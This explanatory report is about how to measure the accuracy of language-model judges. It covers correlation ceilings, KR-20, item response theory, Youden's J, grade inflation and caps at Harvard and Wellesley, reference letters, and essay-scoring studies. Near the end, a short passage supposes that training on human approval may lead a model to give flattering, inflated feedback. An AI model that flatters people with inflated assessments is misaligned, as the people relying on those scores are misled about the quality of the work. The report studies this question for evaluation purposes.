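The mix of cases can change the overall figure even if the judge stays the same. Landesberg's main test used answers of broadly similar quality. Adding one deliberately bad answer to each prompt raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and accuracy without ties from 67.6% to 88.2%, although the judge was no better at comparing the original answers.

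Reporting accuracy by the size of the quality gap makes this visible. The tester sorts the pairs into bands by the difference between their reference labels and reports the number of pairs, the number of ties and the accuracy in each band. For the ten rounded scores, the report would look like this:

| Gap in quality | Pairs | Ties | Accuracy, ties count as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 17 | 14 | 0.59 |
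| 3–5 | 18 | 7 | 0.81 |
| 6–9 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |

The overall accuracy of 0.77 does not describe any of these bands well. A separate row for pairs on either side of the pass mark, or for pairs within the top tenth, would answer the funder's question more directly.

A judge that fails only on small gaps in quality may still be useful for a first sift, but one that fails on large gaps is not. Yu and colleagues found that ties became more common as passages got closer in relevance, as expected, but their models also gave contradictory judgments on nearly a third of the pairs that matched a top passage with an irrelevant one.

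Results for essays with close human scores need some caution, because those scores may put the essays in the wrong order. Another pair of markers might reverse two essays scored 3 and 4, so even a perfect judge would not reach 100%.

### Range restriction and noisy labels

Correlations fall when the works in a test vary little in quality. Suppose a judge's scores correlate with quality at R across all applications, but the tester has only a shortlist chosen for its quality. Let u be the standard deviation of quality in the shortlist divided by its standard deviation among all applications. The correlation in the shortlist is then

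r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²)

If R is 0.7 and the shortlist has half the spread, r = 0.35/√0.6325 = 0.44. The judge makes the same errors, but they are larger relative to the differences between works. The formula assumes that scores rise in a straight line with quality and that the judge's errors are equally large at every level.

Sources disagree about whether to test judges on work of similar quality. *M-GATE* (2026), a study of model output in several languages, treats agreement within a narrow band of quality as uninformative about a judge's validity, because it depends mostly on range restriction. Landesberg recommends testing on close cases when the judge will have to choose between them. Range restriction matters when comparing judges, because a judge with a correlation of 0.44 on a shortlist isn't necessarily worse than one with 0.7 on a full pool. But if the judge's job is to choose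 within the shortlist, 0.44 describes how well it will do, and adjusting the figure up to 0.7 would mislead the funder.

Noisy labels lower the correlation too. Psychometricians use "reliability" for the share of variation in the labels that comes from real differences between works instead of rater error. If the errors in the labels are random,

observed correlation = correlation with true quality × √(reliability of the labels)

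Even a perfect judge's correlation with human ratings can't exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of how safe streets look, the model's correlation with average human ratings was 0.262, and the maximum possible given the noise in those ratings was 0.737. The estimated correlation with error-free ratings was therefore 0.262/0.737 = 0.355, so noise in the ratings explains only a small part of the model's weak result.

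Averaging more ratings per item raises the ceiling. If one rating has reliability ρ, the average of k ratings has reliability kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). For the UK grant reviewers, whose individual scores correlated at 0.24, the ceiling is √0.24 = 0.49 for a single review and 0.70 for an average of three. These figures assume the reviewers were trying to measure the same thing, which is doubtful for grant proposals.

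Matching a human rater is easier than reaching the ceiling, because a typical rater adds noise that an ideal model would not. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) therefore calculates the two standards separately. One UK reviewer's scores correlate with another's at only 0.24, so a judge that reached 0.35 against a single review would beat a typical reviewer but still be well short of the 0.49 ceiling.

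Dividing by the ceiling isn't always appropriate, because the formula assumes that errors in the labels are unrelated to the judge's errors. If reviewers and the judge both overrate polished prose, that shared mistake raises the observed correlation, and dividing by the ceiling raises it further.

### Coefficients that mostly describe the test set

Good labels are expensive, so testers sometimes use statistics from educational testing that need only the judge's verdicts. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how these statistics can fail. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-item checklist, so that the correct verdict on every item was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked each item as present or absent and returned usable verdicts for 180 answers.

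One popular statistic, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient (KR-20), measures whether answers that meet one item on a checklist also tend to meet the others. It was 0.522 on Claude's verdicts and 0.523 on the error-free verdicts, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same as Claude. Many testers would blame the judge for such a low value, even though Claude made errors on only 4.7% of items and its total scores correlated with the correct totals at 0.92.

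The match between 0.522 and 0.523 is partly luck. Random errors at Claude's rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but Claude's errors clustered in certain questions and answers, which raised it again. The simulations are stronger evidence. Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.7% and changed only how much the answers varied in quality. KR-20 rose from 0.01, when all the answers had the same underlying quality, to 0.68, when they varied widely. When the error rate doubled from 10% to 20% and the answers also became more varied, KR-20 barely changed, going from 0.45 to 0.46.

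Zhu proposes calculating any such coefficient on the correct verdicts as well, and reporting the judge's errors directly. Claude accepted 10.4% of missing items and rejected 0.1% of present ones. These error rates show that Claude was too lenient, which KR-20 could not show.

### What item response theory adds

Item response theory is a family of models from educational testing that estimate the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students at the same time. Choi and colleagues adapted one of them to judges. Each piece of work has an unobserved quality θ, and the chance that the judge gives it a score of k or higher is

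P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

The threshold βₖ is the quality at which a work has an even chance of scoring at least k. The discrimination parameter α determines how sharply that chance rises around the threshold. If βₖ is 0, a judge with α = 2 gives a score of at least k to 12% of works with quality −1 and 88% of works with quality 1. With α = 0.5, the figures are 38% and 62%.

This separates faults that a single correlation combines. A severe judge has high thresholds throughout. A judge that gives nearly everything a 7 has a very low threshold for 7 and a very high one for 8, so its scores reveal little about works whose quality falls between those thresholds. A judge with a low α separates works poorly at every threshold. Choi and colleagues fitted separate values of α and β for each of several slightly altered prompts, which also shows whether a typo or a synonym changes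 how the judge uses the scale.

Because θ is estimated from the judge's own scores, the model can be used to check whether a judge measures something consistently, but outside labels are needed to check whether it measures quality. In Choi and colleagues' results for image evaluation, the judges had high marginal reliability (0.80 to 0.96), which is the estimated share of variation that comes from differences in θ instead of estimation error. But their scores had almost no correlation with human scores.

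Zhu objects to how they interpret low values. Choi and colleagues treat marginal reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to be a judge. The formula is

marginal reliability = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average error variance)

The variance of quality depends on which works the tester chose. If it is 1 and the error variance is 0.25, the result is 0.80. Halving the spread of quality reduces its variance to 0.25 and the result to 0.50, so the same judge would pass one test and fail the other.

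Choi and colleagues' data fit this objection. All seven models scored between 0.34 and 0.53 when judging whether chatbot replies were understandable, but mostly above 0.7 when judging the same dialogues for coherence or engagement. Perhaps nearly all the replies were understandable, or the yes-or-no scale was too coarse. Either explanation seems more plausible than all seven models being able to judge coherence and engagement but not understandability. Zhu does credit Choi and colleagues with varying the prompt, because this gives evidence about the judge that a single set of verdicts can't provide.

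### Youden's J and corrected pass rates

When a judge only passes or fails work, two rates describe it. Sensitivity is the share of good work that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad work that it fails. Youden's J combines them:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad work equally often. For a pass/fail judge, AUC equals (1 + J)/2. If Judge B passes the work in its higher group, its sensitivity is 35/40 = 0.875 and its specificity is 45/60 = 0.75, so J is 0.625 and the AUC is again 0.8125.

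Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend J, or equivalently (1 + J)/2, for choosing between judges. In one of their tests, 8.3% of responses broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while another caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has the higher plain accuracy, at 90% compared with 85%, but a judge that never reported a violation would score about 92%. The first judge has the higher J, at 0.61 compared with 0.49.

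They use J because it shows how much a judge shrinks real differences. If the true pass rates of two programmes differ by 10 points and J is 0.6, the judge's pass rates will differ by 6 points on average, provided the judge has the same error rates for both programmes.

The same arithmetic makes it possible to correct a pass rate. If θ now stands for the true pass rate, the judge's expected pass rate is

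p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate the correction with a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If 40% of the work is good, this judge passes 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 54% of all the work. The corrected rate is (0.54 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 40%. This judge's uncorrected pass rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%.

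The correction divides by J, so it also magnifies every error in the inputs. A one-point error in the judge's pass rate becomes 1.7 points when J is 0.6 and 20 points when J is 0.05. At J = 0 the formula cannot be used, because the judge's pass rate no longer depends on how much of the work is good.

J is estimated from human-labelled examples, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that mistakes in those labels distort the estimate. For example, if half the work is good and the human labels are wrong at random in 10% of cases, a true J of 0.6 will appear to be 0.48.

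*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can fail badly. It compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, and Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and the confidence interval for Gemma's J included zero.

The raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points *behind*. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates made this worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. Estimating each model's error rates separately removed the false confidence, but the new interval, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, was too wide to be useful.

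A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the human-labelled sample and uses the judge's other verdicts only to adjust that result, giving them less weight when the judge is poor. It estimated that Gemma was ahead by 14.9 points, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 did not contain the true difference.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises correcting judge-based estimates with this family of methods even when agreement with humans appears high. It advises against using a judge at all when the squared correlation with human labels is below 0.2 (a correlation of about 0.45). Fiedler's biology results support having some such minimum, since no correction there recovered the true difference.

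## What do inflated grades and reference letters show about praise that everyone receives?

Teachers and referees had trouble separating strong work from weak work long before people used language models for it. A transcript full of A's can leave a reader in the same position as the funder whose two proposals both got 7 out of 10. Research on grades and reference letters helps show why praise spreads, whether readers correct for it, and what happens when an institution tries to restore differences in praise.

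### A grades at Harvard

At Harvard College, A's (not counting A-minuses) made up 24% of all grades in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025, according to *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (Claybaugh, 2025). The chance that two grades picked at random would tie at an A therefore rose from about 6% in 2005 to about 36% in 2025.

Claybaugh, the dean of undergraduate education, surveyed faculty and students about this. Faculty reported that grades still separated work that met expectations from work that didn't, but showed little else. "There's not much resolving power at the top," one wrote. Prize committees found it hard to choose between students with identical averages, and for some prizes they relied on confidential letters.

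The cutoff for summa cum laude, Harvard's highest honour for graduates, was a grade average of 3.989 out of 4 in 2025. If an A-minus counts as 3.67, a student who took 32 courses could get one A-minus and still qualify, but not two. One instructor's borderline decision can therefore determine whether a student gets the honour, and small errors in grading matter as much as real differences between students.

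### A higher average and a narrower spread

A rise in grades is inflation only if the work hasn't improved to match. Inflation makes grades less informative because the scale stops at 4.0. The best students' grades can't rise any further, so the other students' grades catch up with them. If every student's grades rose equally, no information would be lost.

In *Graduate grade inflation at a U.S. research-intensive university*, Lee, Kuncel and Sackett (2026) followed about 40,000 graduate students who entered one large university between 1999 and 2020. With their data, we can look at the average grade and the spread of grades separately.

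| Year of admission | Master's: average grade | Master's: standard deviation | Doctoral: average grade | Doctoral: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 3.70 | 0.25 | 3.74 | 0.24 |
| 2010 | 3.68 | 0.26 | 3.77 | 0.21 |
| 2019 | 3.76 | 0.24 | 3.82 | 0.18 |
| 2020 | 3.82 | 0.20 | 3.82 | 0.19 |

Among doctoral students, the average grade rose and the spread of grades shrank by about a fifth. Among master's students, the average rose by 2019 but the spread hardly changed. It narrowed only for the 2020 intake, which had fewer than half the usual number of students and took its courses during the pandemic. Lee and colleagues describe grades in general as increasingly compressed, but their evidence is much stronger for doctoral programmes than for master's programmes.

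Grades may have risen partly because students got better, since scores on the GRE, an entrance test, also rose. But grades still trended upward after Lee and colleagues controlled for those scores. Doctoral grades are unlikely to have converged because the students had become more alike, since the standard deviation of their GRE scores was 10.9 in 1999 and 11.4 in 2020.

A narrow spread of grades or model scores is only a warning sign. *Is the Sky Falling?* (2013) argues for judging grade inflation by its effect on the signalling power of grades, meaning how much a student's grades reveal to employers, colleges and the student. Testing that effect requires comparing grades with an outside measure, such as later job performance, and range restriction will lower any correlation between the two.

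### Why lenient grading spreads

A university that gives a weak student an A helps that student get a better job. The harm falls mostly on other people with A's, because employers come to expect less of anyone with an A. Yang and Yip (2003), in *An Economic Theory of Grade Inflation*, treat this as a free-rider problem. Each university gains from leniency and ignores its effect on the average quality of students with good grades, so the practice spreads from one university to another.

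In *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation*, Chan, Li and Suen (2005) show that a school may inflate its grades even without rivals. In their model, the school has good students and mediocre ones, and the share of good students varies from year to year. The school knows this share, but employers see only how many A's it gave, and they pay graduates what they expect them to be worth. The school wants all its graduates to earn well, but cares more about the good ones.

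Suppose 60% of students are good in a strong year and 30% in a weak year, and one year in four is strong. A good graduate is worth £100 a day to an employer and a mediocre one £60. The school gives good graduates' pay three times as much weight as mediocre graduates' pay.

If employers paid £100 for every A, the school would gain by giving A's to 60% of students even in weak years. Employers expect this, so they pay less for each A when they see that many. The school inflates until it would no longer gain by inflating more often, which happens when it inflates in one weak year out of three. Half of the years with many A's are then weak years, in which only half of the A students are good and the average A student is worth £80. When employers see many A's, they therefore pay £90 for each one, the average of £100 and £80.

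At that wage the school's gain and loss cancel out. Inflating in a weak year raises the pay of 30% of students, the mediocre ones who get A's, by £30 each. It also cuts the pay of the 30% who are good by £10 each, which counts triple. In general, if π is the share of years that are strong, F and U are the shares of good students in strong and weak years, and R is the extra weight on good students, then

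chance of inflating in a weak year = π/(1 − π) × F/U × 1/(R − 1)

up to a maximum of 1. With the numbers above, this is ⅓ × 2 × ½ = ⅓. The chance rises with π, so a school with a reputation for good students inflates more often, because employers find its many A's easier to believe.

Employers in this model are right on average, but they can't undo the harm from inflated grades because they don't know which A students are mediocre. The school also loses, since its good graduates earn £90 instead of £100 in strong years and the school gains nothing in weak years. It would be better off if it could commit to honest grading. In the published version, Chan, Li and Suen (2007) add that inflation makes the matching of graduates to jobs less efficient.

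Chan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to other assessors with a stake in what they assess, such as hi-fi magazines that depend on manufacturers' advertising, auditors who want to keep a client, and investment banks that issue many more "buy" than "sell" recommendations.

The pressures that Harvard's faculty describe fit both theories. About half of those Claybaugh surveyed said they couldn't give students the grades they had earned. Faculty compete for students because high enrolment brings teaching jobs for graduate students and sometimes new posts. They also worry about student ratings, which matter for tenure.

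An article on VoxEU, a site for economic research, argues that strategic grading can benefit employers because the freedom to inflate grades also gives schools more reason to improve their teaching. If teaching improves enough, employers can gain from better graduates even though grades reveal less about each one. But even if employers benefit overall, the grades don't help them choose between two applicants with the same transcript.

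### What grade caps do

In 2004, Wellesley College, a women's college, capped the average grade at 3.33, or B-plus, in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students, although professors could justify exceptions in writing. Science and economics departments already graded below this level, so *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) compared the departments that had to lower their grades with those that didn't.

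Grades in the affected departments fell by 0.17 points relative to other departments. About 29% of their grades were A's before the cap. After the cap, a student's chance of getting an A fell by 14 percentage points. Most of the lost A's and A-minuses became B-range grades, and there was essentially no increase in very low grades. The cap therefore reduced compression at the top of the grading scale, as Wellesley intended.

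A wider spread of grades is useful only if it reflects real differences between students, and one result suggests that it did. Students in the bottom 5% on the verbal entrance test lost 0.30 points, and those in the bottom 5% on a quantitative test lost 0.33, nearly twice the average drop. Students took these tests before the courses, so the scores are an independent measure. The old grades probably hid differences in preparation. Butcher and colleagues also consider a less comfortable explanation, that greater pressure over grades made some students perform worse. Black students' grades fell by 0.36, and the pattern for students with low test scores remained when the analysis excluded black students.

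Grading more honestly made the affected departments less popular with students. Enrolment in the courses under the cap fell by about 19% relative to other departments, and the number of students majoring in those subjects fell by about 30%. Students also rated their professors 0.11 points lower on a four-point scale, and the share who strongly recommended them fell by five percentage points from 61%.

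That last result and Claybaugh's report that grades predict student ratings only slightly at Harvard could both be true, though they seem to conflict. When almost every course gives mostly A's, grading varies too little between courses to produce a strong correlation, whereas Wellesley's cap changed the grades in whole departments at once.

Publishing more information about grades has not worked as well as capping them. In 1996, Cornell University began publishing the median grade of each course, intending the information for employers. The medians also helped students find leniently graded courses. Butcher and colleagues cite research showing that more students then chose those courses, which accelerated grade inflation.

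Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 in May 2026 to cap A's at 20% of the undergraduates in a course, plus four students, according to the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*. A seminar of 10 can therefore give six A's, and a lecture course of 150 can give 34. A-minuses are not limited. Because Harvard has many small classes, supporters expect about a third of all letter grades to be A's. The cap takes effect in autumn 2027, and Harvard will review it after three years, according to Willingham (2026), in *Harvard admits it was too easy to get A grades, vows crackdown*.

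The faculty also voted, by 498 to 157, to use average percentile rank instead of grade averages when awarding honours and prizes. Percentile rank shows where a student stood among classmates, so a lenient instructor can't raise it by giving everyone higher grades. The ranks will stay internal, so employers will see only the letter grades and will still have to guess how an A in one course compares with an A in another.

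Critics of the cap called it harsh and said it intruded on academic freedom. Some also feared it would increase competition and stress among students. In the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *On the urgency of reining in A's*, committee members reply that fear of spoiling a perfect average already causes anxiety, and that students will have more reason to form study groups if not everyone can get an A. They also distinguish their plan from Princeton's, which began in 2004 and lasted a decade. Princeton limited A's and A-minuses together to 35%, but applied the limit to a department's average over several years rather than to individual courses, so professors still had the same reasons to be lenient.

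The Harvard Crimson's student editorial *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) argues that a common standard doesn't require a common distribution, an objection that matters for any forced ranking. Musicians have to pass an audition to join the Harvard-Radcliffe Orchestra, and most students in the hardest mathematics course are exceptional before they start. If 15 of 30 students in such a course do outstanding work, five of them must get a lower grade, because the cap allows only ten A's. Percentile rank has the same weakness, because the same work ranks lower among stronger classmates.

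The editorial also warns that instructors who must find differences may turn to punctuality, short written tasks and very detailed rubrics. The same risk applies to a model told to spread out its scores. A cap guarantees that assessments differ, but an assessor who can't tell excellent work from good work will have to use some other criterion to separate them.

### Readers correct too little for leniency

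Lenient grading would matter less if the people reading the grades corrected for it. *Inflated Applicants* (Swift, Moore and colleagues, 2013) tested whether professionals do this. In the study, 23 admissions staff at a selective American university assessed nine fictional applicants to a business school. The applicants came from colleges where the average grade was 2.4, 3.0 or 3.6, and their own grades were 0.3 below that average, equal to it, or 0.3 above it.

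The staff had the information they needed to compare applicants fairly. The instructions described the colleges as similar in quality and selectivity. Each file gave the college's average, how far the applicant was above or below it, and the average grade in each of ten courses. Staff who used this information properly would have ignored which college an applicant came from.

| Applicant's grade | College average 2.4 | College average 3.0 | College average 3.6 |
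|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below average | 0% admitted | 4% | 30% |
| Average | 9% | 57% | 91% |
| 0.3 above average | 26% | 87% | 96% |

Overall, the staff admitted 72% of applicants from the most lenient colleges and 12% from the toughest. A below-average student from a lenient college had a slightly better chance of being admitted than an above-average student from a tough one. Yet when Swift and colleagues asked, the staff on average rated a college's average grade about as important as the applicant's own.

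They did make some allowance for lenient grading. The colleges' averages differed by up to 1.2 points, and students differed from their college's average by up to 0.6 points in total. Each difference changed admission rates by about 60 percentage points. A point of lenient grading therefore raised admission rates roughly half as much as a point of real merit, when it should not have raised them at all.

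Business executives did better on a similar task. Swift and colleagues asked 129 of them to rate airport managers by the share of flights that left on time, at airports where the usual share was either 85% or 70%. Managers at the easier airports got higher ratings, but only by about half a point on a seven-point scale. At a given airport, managers who performed well were rated about 2.5 points higher than those who performed poorly. It may have helped that the executives saw figures for the five years before each manager arrived and the five years after.

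A third experiment ruled out the possibility that the lenient group was actually better. Participants chose three of six contestants in a game of guessing people's weight. They knew that Swift and colleagues had picked three contestants at random and counted their guesses as correct only within 4 pounds, but had allowed the other three 30 pounds. Participants also saw every guess and the true weight. Even so, 81% of the contestants they chose had been scored leniently. The mistake did little harm in this game, because the contestants differed little in skill.

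Swift and colleagues found a similar pattern in real admissions data from four American business schools. Even after they controlled for test scores, interviews and college rankings, applicants from colleges with higher average grades were more likely to be admitted. This evidence is weaker than the experiments, because the colleges with higher grades may have been better in ways the rankings didn't measure.

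These results make it unwise to rely on a warning that a judge is lenient. Many people who see a score of 8 from a judge whose average is 8 will probably still take it as praise, even with the average printed beside it. A tester can avoid this by converting the scores to ranks or calibrated values before anyone sees them. Taking inflated scores at face value also makes the signalling problem worse, since Chan and colleagues show that schools inflate grades more when some employers take them at face value.

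### What reference letters add

Prize committees that turn to reference letters face a similar problem. Applicants choose people who like them, and people who could write only a weak letter often decline. *A Meta-analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014) found that letters predicted later performance weakly and generally added little for a reader who already had grades and test scores, according to NeoAcademic's summary, *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?*

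The main exception was degree completion among graduate students, where letters added a little information. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that completion depends more on motivation, which tests and grades may capture less well. Most of their analyses drew on only five or six studies, so the estimates are imprecise.

Praise can be uninformative when strong and weak applicants receive similar amounts of it. In *A novel faculty development tool for writing a letter of recommendation*, Saudek, Treat and colleagues (2020) studied 30 letters to a children's medicine training programme, ten each from the top, middle and bottom thirds of its ranking of applicants. They counted the desirable abilities each letter described, such as leadership, compassion and professionalism. The averages were 7.6, 7.1 and 6.9, a difference small enough to be chance. The scorers also agreed poorly about abilities,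 at 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Stock phrases separated the applicants better. Saudek and colleagues gave points for phrases such as "I give my highest recommendation" and deducted them for ones such as "performed at expected level". The top group averaged 5.7 points, the middle group 2.9 and the bottom group 2.3, and the scorers agreed closely, at 0.82. So the useful information was mostly in conventional phrases, and even these mainly distinguished the top group from the other two. The programme presumably used the letters when it ranked the applicants, so the scores and the rankings aren't fully independent.

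*What aspects of letters of recommendation predict performance in medical school?* (2014) avoids that weakness by comparing letters with students' later performance. Very few features of the letters predicted it, and two that did are things a referee can't write about everyone. Students whose referees rated them "the best" among their peers were more likely to join an honour society, and students whose letters contained comments that weren't positive were more likely to finish near the bottom of the class.

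### Whether readers understand the code

A letter can also fail if the reader misses a distinction the writer draws. *Do Program Directors of Anesthesiology Residency Programs Interpret Narrative Letters of Recommendation as Intended?* (Pianello, Abouezzi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with five real letters in which one programme director had intended to describe an outstanding, an excellent, a very good, an acceptable and a problematic applicant. Ten other directors read the letters with names removed and placed each one on the same scale.

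The readers' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the writer's intentions, but only 48% matched the intended category. Readers rated the top two letters correctly 13 times out of 19, and the other three only 9 times out of 27. Six of nine readers rated the "very good" applicant as excellent, and three of nine rated the "problematic" applicant as very good.

The letters worked fairly well for choosing between these five applicants, since no reader put either of the two weakest in the top two categories. But they worked badly for deciding whether an applicant was good enough, because a third of readers would have missed a serious warning. The design also raised the correlation, as Pianello and colleagues used letters that covered the whole range of quality and shared one writer's style. They cite a study in orthopaedic surgery that found low correlations between what writers meant and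 what readers understood.

### Standardised letters in emergency medicine

In 1995, American emergency medicine programme directors set up a task force to replace free-form reference letters with a shorter standard form. *A 30-year History of the Emergency Medicine Standardized Letter of Evaluation* (Hegarty, Hegarty and colleagues, 2025) describes how the form changed after that. The first version asked letter writers to rate qualities such as work ethic, give an overall assessment, and estimate where the applicant would appear on their own list of candidates.

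The 2012 version replaced many of the adjectives with comparisons to other applicants. For example, writers had to choose a band such as "Top 10%" instead of describing how likely the applicant was to get a place. The form included a question about whether the writer sat on the committee that ranked candidates, and it limited written comments to 250 words. It was also renamed from a letter of recommendation to a letter of evaluation, because its purpose was not necessarily to recommend the student anymore.

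Some writers altered the form, which made their answers harder to compare. The directors' council responded with guidelines and training, and in 2016 it introduced an electronic version that writers couldn't modify. The electronic form also created a database of ratings, so researchers could see which writers were more lenient. Ratings were higher from writers who had less experience, writers who wrote fewer letters, and writers who were assessing students from their own institution.

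Hegarty and colleagues report that readers read the standard letters faster than free-form ones and agreed more about what they meant. Revisions to the form, together with training, reduced signs of leniency. Setting each rating in the software to the middle of the scale by default and warning writers who chose an extreme also reduced them. The warning could also discourage deserved top ratings, so less leniency doesn't by itself show that the letters separate applicants better.

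The strongest evidence that they do is national data presented in 2025, which show an association between how competitive applicants looked on the form and several later outcomes, including their ratings during training and whether they completed it. Earlier studies were small, and some used unvalidated outcome measures.

The repair remains incomplete, because institutions still differ widely in how they rate and whether they follow the written standards. Some studies have also found sex and racial bias in parts of the form. Writers have reason to worry about giving low ranks when others avoid them, because readers may treat a low rank as a red flag. In 2022 the council removed some of the comparisons with other applicants and added questions about whether a student met a fixed standard. A judge used both to rank work and to decide whether it passes needs both comparisons and fixed standards.

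### Where the comparison with models fails

Unlike a professor, a model judge doesn't need to fill a course, deal with complaints or earn tenure, but its training could also push it toward generous feedback. Developers commonly train models on human approval, and if people prefer encouraging feedback, a model may learn to give it. The research on grades can't show whether this happens, but studies of flattery by models test it more directly.

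A tendency to please also can't explain all the compression in model scores. A lenient professor raises the grades of weak students but has no reason to mark down the best ones. The models that Rangel and Davalos tested on school essays scored weak essays too high and the best essays too low. Inflated grades cluster at the top of the scale, whereas many model scores cluster in the middle, so a remedy for one problem may not help much with the other.

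Caps are also hard to apply to model feedback. An instructor can limit A's to 20% because all the students' work is available before the grades are due. A model that scores each piece alone can't compare it with the others, so it can't keep to a quota. Someone has to give it several pieces to compare, or rank its scores afterwards. Ranking doesn't break ties, and if the scores are mostly noise, the ranks will be too.

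Chan and colleagues trace grade inflation to a school's inability to commit to honest grading, since employers can't check how many of its students were good. People testing a model have a major advantage because they can give it work of known quality, keep the model version and instructions fixed, and publish the results. They can then have the same model assess the work again with the author's name removed, or assess a deliberately weakened version. Pianello's experiment adapts well to written comments, because people can read a model's comments without the scores and try to guess how good each piece was.

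## Do model scores separate strong essays from weak ones?

Essays are useful for testing model scores because teachers and examiners have already marked so many of them. The results vary widely. Models given only an essay and instructions usually rank essays better than chance but not quite as well as a trained marker. Some systems that learn from local marks, see sample answers or compare essays in pairs match or come close to human markers.

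### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli ran one of the most thorough tests, using the 977 Brazilian practice essays described earlier and 1,400 English essays from a public dataset. Two trained raters had independently scored each English essay, which provides a human benchmark that the Brazilian essays lack. Each of the twelve model judges scored every essay at least three times, except that Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through and did not score the English essays. The judges returned only scores, without writing an analysis first, so the results may not apply to judges that reason before scoring.

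Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. Readers cannot fully verify this, because the dated record was kept in Sunkavalli's own files and the public copy was posted only after data collection. But Sunkavalli reports two failed predictions as prominently as the successful ones. One was that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with humans, but the study could not detect such a change.

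The twelve judges ordered the Brazilian essays about equally well, although their average scores differed by as much as 219 points. Their correlations with the human scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.56. If a judge's scores and the human scores both follow a bell curve, a correlation of r means that the judge and the humans order a share ½ + arcsin(r)/π of essay pairs the same way, which is 66 to 69% of pairs for these judges.

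Trained human raters differ much less in severity than the model judges do. On the English essays, the two human raters' average scores differed by no more than 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages were spread over 15 to 33% of it. A judge's severity also changed with the task. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient judge of the Brazilian essays, but its scores on the English essays averaged 19% of the scale below the human scores.

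### How much of the compression is real?

On average, the twelve judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this pattern is general severity, because the judges averaged 88 points below the human scores across all essays. Adjusted for that severity, their scores would be 150 points too high for the weakest fifth and 128 points too low for the strongest.

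Regression to the mean explains some of what remains. Suppose 70% of the variation in human scores comes from real differences in quality and the rest is marking error. Essays that scored 200 points below average are then only about 140 points below average in quality, because markers graded many of them unusually harshly. A perfect judge would score these essays 60 points above the human score, and would score the top essays below it for the same reason. The judge would seem to compress the scale even though its scores were accurate. Sunkavalli therefore treats the 62 and 216 as upper bounds.

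The English essays allow a fairer check because Sunkavalli grouped them by the first rater's score and compared the judges with the second rater, whose errors did not affect the grouping. All eleven judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets of essays. A third set showed no compression, and the pattern reversed on the fourth, a set of long narratives. Compression is therefore real, but it varies by task, so a tester has to check for it on each new one.

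### Judges compared with a second human rater

On the English essays, the best model judges' scores had correlations of 0.51 to 0.69 with one human rater's scores, depending on the essay set, while the other human rater's had correlations of 0.62 to 0.77. By the same bell-curve formula, the judges would order 67 to 74% of essay pairs the same way as the first rater, and the other rater would order 71 to 78% the same way. On the long narratives, the best judge had a higher correlation than the other rater, 0.69 compared with 0.62. Picking the best of eleven judges after seeing the results makes the models look somewhat better than they are, but the gap between the models and the human in ordering essays is still modest.

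The gap is larger when the scores have to be right on the scale:

| English essay set | Typical gap between the two human raters | Best judge's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.63 points | 0.85 points |
| Set 2 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Set 7 | 1.88 | 3.54 |
| Set 8 (long narratives) | 2.74 | 2.63 |

Sunkavalli also applied a pass mark of 4 out of 6 to Set 1, with the second human rater's score as the reference. Of all the essays, 66% passed with the second rater but failed with the median judge, and 4% passed with the second rater but failed with the first.

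### What repeated scoring and anchor essays repair

Sunkavalli divided the variation in the judges' Brazilian scores by source. Differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 57%, differences in severity between judges for 17%, disagreements between judges about particular essays for 14%, and changes when a judge scored the same essay again for 8%. (Differences between essay topics made up most of the rest.)

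Averaging repeated scores reduces only the last of these. The consistency of an average of k scores is

consistency = essay variance / (essay variance + repeat variance / k)

With the study's average variances of 13,716 and 1,877, consistency is 0.88 for a single score and 0.96 for an average of three. But averaging doesn't correct a judge that scores 189 points too low. Much of the variation between repeats came from the temperature, a setting that adds randomness to a model's output, so lowering it achieves much of the same effect without repeated scoring.

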